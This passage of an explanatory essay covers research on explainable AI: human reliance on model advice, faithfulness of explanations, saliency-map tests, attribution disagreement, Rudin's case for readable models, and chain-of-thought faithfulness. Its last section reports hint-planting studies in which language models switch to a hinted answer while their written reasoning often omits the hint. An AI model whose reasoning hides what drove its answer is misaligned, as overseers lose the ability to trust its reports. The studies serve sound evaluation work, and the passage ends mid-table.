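A model that is wrong four times in ten leaves a lot of room for improvement. Rearranging the condition for improvement shows that the person lowers accuracy once p exceeds r / (r + 1 − a). For the logic questions with explanations, that threshold is 0.475 / 0.583, or about 81%. If the students kept the same habits with a model that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall to 85%. Their habits might change, since people who notice that a model is nearly always right tend to defer to it more, but then they would probably catch fewer of its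 errors too.

In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each visual puzzle first alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and then after also seeing an explanation. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% with the answer, and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 when they saw the answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

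### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's theory is that an explanation helps people decide to the extent that it lets them check the answer, which may explain why explanations help with logic questions and not with visual puzzles. Their example is a maze. If a model's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the model also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which are probably very slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

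An explanation can lose most of its benefit when the question changes slightly. If people have to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the route to one exit doesn't help much, because they still have to find the other two routes. Even in the simple maze, checking a drawn route is better at confirming an answer than refuting it. A line that runs through a wall proves that this route fails, but there may be another route to the exit.

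The same type of explanation can help people check a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trustworthy encyclopaedia article, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born. If it highlights a film reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the model called the review positive, but not that the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

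Loan explanations are more like the film review. A SHAP score tells the officer how much an applicant's debt contributed to her refusal, but it doesn't let him confirm that she would have defaulted. Nothing on her form could fully confirm that, because repayment depends partly on future events. On this theory, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, because a route drawn through the maze is just as easy to check however the model found it.

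Guo and colleagues argue in a footnote that an ideally rational person who saw the case and the model's recommendation would gain nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, since it contains no new information. Real people don't have the time or ability to extract everything from a file. If that is the only reason they need explanations, a good explanation saves them work. But Guo and colleagues assume the person already knows how the model's answers relate to the truth, and a loan officer usually has to find that out.

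Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that the explanation let people check the model's answer in five of these tasks, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the pair did not do better than both. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well with the model's answer and its confidence as with an explanation.

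The pattern is impressively clean, but one reason for caution is that Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. Knowing the results could lead someone to call an explanation checkable because people managed to use it. Researchers need to test the theory with experiments in which they set the difficulty of checking in advance.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had a simulated AI to help them find the exit of a maze. The experiments measured overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction.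 Overreliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow, and when they paid more for correct answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they could gain. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many won't bother. The researchers think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they used tasks like this. For example, reading an explanation of a reading comprehension answer takes about as long as reading the passage.

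In one of those earlier experiments, in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice with explanations on logic questions and on whether reviews were positive. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that people could not improve their accuracy just by agreeing with the model. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, and on the questions the model got wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it. The two sets of results are consistent if the difference lies in how much effort it takes to check an answer. Being shown a route through a hard maze saves a great deal of work, but a reader checking an argument about a logic question still has to solve roughly the original problem.

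But Cohen and colleagues also used logic questions, and reused the expert explanations from Bansal's experiment. Students scored 55.5% with those explanations, below the model's own 60%, and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations. This fits Fok and Weld's theory only if the machine-written explanations were easier to check, which they may have been. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations can make the structure of a written argument explicit, whereas a reader has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. They also warn that their two tasks differed in the model, the explanations and the reliability of the probabilities, so they can't isolate a cause. Nobody timed how long students took to find a flaw in either kind of explanation, so the idea that the machine-written ones were easier to check fits the scores but is untested.

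Medical advice is usually difficult to check on the spot. In the antidepressant experiment mentioned earlier, by Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021), explanations of wrong recommendations misled the 220 clinicians. A list of the patient characteristics behind a recommendation can't show that the drug will work, so the theory correctly predicts no benefit. The theory doesn't by itself predict harm, so Fok and Weld also rely on a finding from several studies that people can trust a recommendation more just because it comes with an explanation, even a poor one.

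Marusich and colleagues found the same tendency with fluent written explanations. They gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o and asked them to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Participants followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mostly slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off.

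Some designers try to make people think before relying on the model, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing, led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, so r probably rose and a probably fell. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies that choose software by asking employees what they prefer may pick a less effective design.

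The checkability theory explains the failures well. Explanations rarely help people beat the model at tasks like predicting income, reoffending or repayment, and it is hard to see how they could. The theory's account of the successes depends largely on mazes and factual questions, where a right answer comes with something close to proof.

### Arguments for and against an answer

People who can't check an answer might still judge it better after hearing the case against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to read the explanations but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and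 four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it. The other two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups got arguments that the answer was right, and the other got arguments for and against it.

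Palod and colleagues report the share of answers that people judged correct and the share of those that were actually wrong, which they call false trust. Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so dividing by 0.5 gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted. For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5, or 54%. The same method gives the share of right answers that people accepted.

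| What people saw | Judged correct | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54% | 60% |
| Chain of thought | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54% | 75% |
| Summary of it | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51% | 66% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58% | 74% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 47% | 68% |

The paper's figures don't support its abstract's claim that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided explanations help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the chain of thought judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as with two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% for people who saw the answer alone. They accepted just as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, but many more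 right ones. People who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. One-sided explanations come closest to the abstract's description, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

People shown two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, which matters if a wrong answer has serious consequences. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements. If two-sided explanations had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large roughly three times in ten, and more often if some participants are generally more trusting than others. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these figures. The rise from 60% to 75% in right answers accepted with a chain of thought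 is less likely to be due to chance.

These results are also mild evidence against the view that explanations help only when people can check the answer. The researchers chose participants who mostly couldn't, yet every kind of explanation was associated with better judgements. Perhaps the participants could check some of the steps, or took a muddled explanation as a warning. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%).

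Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations favourably, but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the answer was given, while the chains of thought, whether or not they were faithful, came from the model that gave the answer.

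### Learning when to defer

An officer who can't check individual recommendations may still learn from experience how far to rely on the model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people can learn this, but only if someone tells them how their decisions turned out. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the model argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

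When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful models later persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat these two models as equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the models from the beginning rather than gradually gaining confidence in a good one, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

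A bank's loan officer gets this kind of feedback on approvals months or years later, when some borrowers default, but never on refusals. He could work for ten years with a model that wrongly refuses people and never see anything that would make him trust it less.

Marusich and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every decision, but the written explanations still seemed to make them follow wrong predictions more often. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn which explanations to distrust, or the good and bad explanations may have been too similar to tell apart.

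### Reasons that people would rather not see

All of these experiments showed participants the explanation. In an office, the officer often has to click to see it and may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Recruiting News Network reports 2,512 participants. The trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes the choice as approving both of two loans or only one.

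When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A loan officer who doesn't know why the model prefers one applicant can follow its recommendation, collect his bonus and feel he has done nothing wrong.

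Two further results support this interpretation over laziness. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial, and when he hid the borrowers' demographic details. Reading the explanation presumably took about as much effort in those cases, but people no longer risked learning anything uncomfortable.

Participants in a second experiment undervalued explanations for a different reason. They had private information, and an explanation would have helped them combine it with the AI's prediction and decide more accurately. Suppose an officer knows that an applicant is about to start a better job. An explanation could show him whether the model's prediction is based on her current salary, in which case his knowledge should change the decision, or on something unrelated. Chan found that people didn't think through what they would do in each case, so they didn't see how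 useful the explanation would be.

In an article republished by Infobae, Chan argues that organisations can't let people choose whether to use explanations when their incentives favour not knowing. He recommends training and incentives that lead employees to review and document the explanations. It would also help if the bank didn't tie the officer's pay to how many of his borrowers repay, since he is supposed to catch unfair refusals.

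However, making people look at explanations may not be enough. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a study in which people used a biased model to predict whether applicants for very small loans would repay them. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the model used a protected characteristic, such as gender, but not when it used a proxy, such as an applicant's university. Whether or not participants noticed anything unfair, explanations led them to accept more of the model's biased decisions.

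This last finding seems to conflict with Chan's, in which people who learned of the bias were more likely to override the model. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which result a bank should expect. Both indicate that people can act only on what the explanation makes obvious, and a branch code that stands in for ethnicity is easy to miss. In the study of small loans, participants became significantly more aware of the unfairness when the researchers told them about both the model's bias and the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic. Someone first has to discover the bias and the link by studying many decisions together.

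A loan officer who overrides a model's recommendation because it penalises women may lower the pair's accuracy at predicting repayment. Whether the override is a mistake depends on what the bank wants from the officer or on what the law requires, and the formula for joint accuracy includes neither.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most methods of explanation have never faced a test like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 of them mentioned something like a user evaluation or human feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128 had actually tested their method on people, or 0.7% of the total. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the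 number as 126 in its own article.)

The true share of papers that tested their method with people is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "experiment" or "evaluation", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" or "60 participants". An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated their method with users. Suh and colleagues note that even if their figure were ten times too low, 93% of papers would still lack such a test. Some of the 18,254 papers also didn't need one, for example if they offered a faster way to compute Shapley values.

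The quality of the tests may be a bigger problem than their number. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many tested students when the intended users were doctors or pilots. Many also did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one. The one-sided explanations in Palod's experiment would have scored highest on such questions, even though the people who read them accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

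## When an explanation of a prediction misdescribes the model

People who say an explanation helped them understand a model usually can't know whether it described the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output.

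If the bank's model refused the applicant because of her branch code, a letter attributing the refusal to her debts would be plausible but unfaithful. A letter citing the branch code would be faithful, but she would probably think it was a mistake. If the bank asked applicants to rate the two letters, they would rate the unfaithful one higher.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

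Researchers therefore have to test explanations against the model. In an erasure test, they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. The bank could blank out the branch code and run the form again. The test works best when features contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg call questionable. Model A, for example, refuses anyone with low income or high debt. The applicant has both, so erasing her debt would not change the refusal, even though the debt alone was enough to cause it.

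Another test runs the explanation as a model and counts how often its output matches the original's. This test can miss a wrong explanation because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose each branch of a bank has only served customers from one postcode. A rule based on postcodes could then reproduce every past refusal by a model that uses branch codes. The bank would discover the difference only when someone applied at a branch that served a different postcode from her own.

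### Following a model, its parts or a single run

Even a letter that accurately explains one refusal leaves most of the model unknown. If the applicant learns that the branch code decided her case, she still can't tell what the model would do with her form at another branch, or with twice the debt. She could predict this if the model were transparent to her.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an application and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, like the points for debt on a scorecard. Algorithmic transparency is about how the model is trained. For linear models, training provably reaches a single solution, which is useful to a bank that retrains its model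 every month. Lipton notes that deep learning offers no such guarantee.

A model can be easy to follow on one case even when it is impossible to survey as a whole. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million end points, but an officer can follow one application through it by answering 20 questions. Lipton thinks a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large tree. Individual parts of a model can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

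*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts readable models by these three properties, and limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that people can examine the mathematical route from input to output. Lipton meant that people understand the training, so a bank that advertises algorithmic transparency could mean either.

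Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, writes about scientists who depend on computer systems too complex to follow. She distinguishes three forms of transparency: knowing the algorithm, knowing how programmers turned it into code, and knowing how that code ran on particular hardware and data. Suppose the bank's algorithm is sound and the code is correct, but one night a branch sent monthly salaries instead of the yearly ones the model uses. Only someone who could trace that night's run would find out why the model refused a well-paid applicant. Creel recommends aiming for whichever form is most useful for the task. At the bank, an applicant appealing a refusal may need a record of the run, while an auditor checking for discrimination needs the algorithm.

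### Scrambling a network's weights

Saliency maps, which brighten the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, are especially easy to believe. If the bright pixels outline a bird and the label is "bird", most people will conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network's training at all. They used a network trained to recognise objects in photographs to make a saliency map for a picture of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, made the map again and compared it with the original. They repeated this one block of layers at a time, moving towards the input, until after 17 steps they had erased everything the network had learned. A map that describes what a network has learned should look very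 different by then.

Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, produced practically the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

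With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, because the method multiplies gradients by the picture's pixel values. The map's signs show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and these stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. Someone who looked only at the bright areas could mistake a randomised network's map for one from the trained network.

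In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise them. It learned more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The guided backpropagation map for this network still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

They compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector has no access to the network, yet its pictures closely resemble some saliency maps. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, an edge detector would still have outlined the horse, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the animal's shape.

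*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. It highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because those pictures contained little besides the labelled object to highlight.

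*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this test to an image classifier called HiT, whose maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which goes too far, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe the model. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, so failing it is a good reason to distrust a method, at least for that task.

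### Different answers from different methods

A bank that can't check an explanation directly might run several attribution methods and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and financial companies who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

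Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. For two explanations E₁ and E₂,

feature agreement = |topₖ(E₁) ∩ topₖ(E₂)| / k

which is the share of the k highest-ranked features that the explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only features that also hold the same position in both. Suppose LIME ranks the applicant's debt, income and branch code highest, in that order, while SHAP ranks debt, branch code and years in her job. Their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

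The researchers then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS data, which has seven. (COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.) Feature agreement on the COMPAS data looks better than it is, because two methods that each picked five of the seven features at random would share 71% of their picks on average. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most comparisons.

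On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But plain gradients and integrated gradients consistently disagreed with each other, as one would expect of methods that measure different things.

Two methods can therefore disagree and both be faithful, as with the three accurate explanations of the refusal under model A. But people tend to read all such explanations as answers to the same question. If one explanation convinces the officer that bankruptcy made a refusal more likely, and another convinces him that it made a refusal less likely, at least one of those beliefs is false.

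Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, mostly experienced users, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, people based their choice on a method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. That explanation is the more plausible one, but it may be less faithful to the model. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of deciding, but this figure is based on 14 people. Two of the 14 suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

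*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would spare the officer some confusion, but methods can agree and still misdescribe the model. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

Retraining can cause disagreement even if the bank uses only one method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be all of faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. Suppose the loan form asks for both salary and income tax, which rise and fall together. The bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on salary and the other on tax. A faithful ranking would put salary first for one model and tax first for the other, so it would not be stable. A ranking that stayed the same would misdescribe one of the models. The bank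 could decline to rank salary against tax, but then the ranking would be incomplete.

The researchers call their core proof "deliberately simple" and have verified it with software. The theorem is a concern for a bank that publishes one ranking but retrains its model every month. It doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for the particular model that refused the applicant.

### What the shares leave open

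Even for a single fixed model, the shares may not show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases.

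A method is linear if it handles each effect separately. When a model f only adds up one effect for each feature of an application x, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, a linear method must give each feature the share it would get if that feature's effect were the whole model.

Suppose the bank is considering two such models, C and D. Each awards points for income and adds them to the points for everything else. The applicant earns £40,000, and the reference cases are one person who earns £20,000 and another who earns £60,000.

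| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Points for £20,000 | 10 | 60 |
| Points for £40,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Points for £60,000 | 70 | 20 |
| Average of the two reference cases | 40 | 40 |
| Income's share for the applicant | +10 | +10 |

A pay rise would increase the applicant's score under model C and reduce it under model D. But income gets a share of +10 under both, so an officer who sees only the share can't tell the models apart.

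The theorem generalises this. Suppose the officer uses a rule to guess, from the shares alone, whether a score rises or falls with income. Take the rising model on which his rule does worst, and the falling model on which it does worst. His chances of being right about these two models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin would give him 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to a feature at all.

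The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the reference cases must include values outside the range the officer is asking about. If he wants to know the effect of a £5,000 rise, £20,000 and £60,000 are outside that range. Second, the possible models must include some that behave in either way near the applicant's income and then change elsewhere to produce the same average. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

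A worst-case guarantee may not be needed if trained models are usually well behaved, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They changed features by up to a tenth of their range and checked how well the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results support the theorem, but the tabular networks were small, so the experiments don't show how often larger commercial models have the same problem.

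*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different failure of feature attribution, which occurs in very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead and proves a positive result for these scores.

Bilodeau's theorem leaves other ways to get an answer. Attribution methods describe the behaviour of linear models correctly. For a tiny change in the input, the gradient gives the answer. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The researchers calculate that, if a model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would show with over 90% reliability whether it responds noticeably to small changes in a group of ten features. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but many practical questions are much narrower. To find out what a £5,000 rise would do for the applicant,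 the officer can enter £45,000 on her form and run the model once.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations shouldn't be trying to explain opaque models in the first place, at least when the stakes are high. The argument in Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, runs roughly as follows:

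1. A post hoc explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the opaque model's behaviour.
2. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, it would be equivalent to that model, and the bank could use it instead.
3. Since the bank still needs the opaque model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
4. People can't know whether it is wrong in the case before them, so they can't trust the explanation or the model.
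5. In most high-stakes work, a readable model can be about as accurate.
6. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

The first premise fits a LIME explanation, but not every explanation is a copy of the model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of £45,000, and running the model confirms this. The statement is true of the model, even though it leaves out nearly everything else the model does.

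Rudin also objects that explanations may leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". She adds that a copy of a model can match its outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

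The fourth premise sets a very high standard. In Rudin's example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, so it can't be trusted. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, but they want researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. Suppose a simple rule matches the bank's model for 98% of salaried applicants and 58% of self-employed ones. If four in five applicants are salaried, overall agreement is 90%. A bank that knew this breakdown could reasonably use the rule to explain its decisions to salaried applicants and look for a better explanation for self-employed ones.

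Scientists also learn from models they know to be false. An astronomer can treat a planet as a single point and still calculate its orbit very accurately. Lipton similarly argues that a post hoc explanation can be informative without showing how a model works. But the astronomer knows what she left out and roughly how much it matters. An officer who receives three LIME weights usually doesn't, unless someone tells him how well the weighted sum fits the model near this applicant.

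Rudin's conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. Her best evidence is a three-rule model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

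A computer found those three rules by minimising

share of errors + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up for a shorter list. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, though it took less than a minute for the Florida data. Rudin admits that readable models can take much more work than opaque ones, and that many organisations lack people with the training to build them.

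Her argument suits lending well. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum, partly because people can interpret it. When Krishna and colleagues trained four models on the German credit data, logistic regression got 74% of test cases right, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) 75%, and a neural network 70%. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 200 test applicants, but they give a bank no reason to prefer the neural network.

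A bank would still have to check that a supposedly readable model is readable. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers used to regard attention, which sets how much weight a language network gives to each word, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether it accurately reflects how the network makes its predictions.

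Readable models are also not available for every task. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, where readability is harder to define, although she thinks designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. She suggests barring companies from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists, which would still allow opaque models where none does. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are.

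Under either version, a hospital could still use an opaque model to read X-rays if no readable model worked as well, and post hoc explanations would then be of some use. Rudin herself gives the example of a neural network that picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some X-ray images because of the equipment used. She writes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed this.

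## When a language model's written reasoning serves as its explanation

Nobody can read a large language model the way Rudin wants people to read a scorecard, but many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they answer. This text is called the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, an officer could open the record of a refusal and read several pages about the applicant's income, debts and years in her job, ending in a decision.

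A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, choosing each piece by running all the text so far, including its own, through its layers. Once it has written "her debts are 75% of her income", those words are part of the input for every later word, including the decision. The written reasoning, or trace, can therefore help to produce the answer, which a SHAP score or a letter written afterwards can't. Long traces became a central feature of leading models in late 2024 and early 2025, with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026).

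MYCIN printed the rules it used, which gave its users a record of the steps the program ran. A language model's trace is easily mistaken for the same kind of record, but it is the output of a network as opaque as any other, and nothing ensures that it includes everything that influenced the answer. Developers also train these models largely by rewarding right answers, so a trace that omits half of what led to a right answer gets the same reward as a complete one. Šekrst compares a strong model's trace to a press release issued after the decision.

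The comparison better fits a summary of the trace or an explanation written after the decision. Many products show users only a summary, which can introduce mistakes and can't restore anything the trace left out. If the applicant later asks the model why it refused her, it will write a new explanation, which can't have influenced the refusal. Researchers have mostly tested the raw trace. An officer who sees "the model's reasoning" on a screen should first find out whether he is reading the raw trace, a summary, or a later explanation.

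### Planting a hint

Suppose the bank's model approves an application. An analyst then resubmits the same form with one added line, "The branch manager expects a refusal." If the model now refuses, the line very probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would include it as a reason. The analyst can check for this without understanding the network.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

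Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for a given question. The models were told, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that they had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from an answer key accessed without authorisation. Young counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. There were 10,276 of these across the five text hints; the sixth hint changed the order of the options. The table shows the share of those 10,276 cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods, and the gap between the methods in percentage points.

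| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then a panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
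| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
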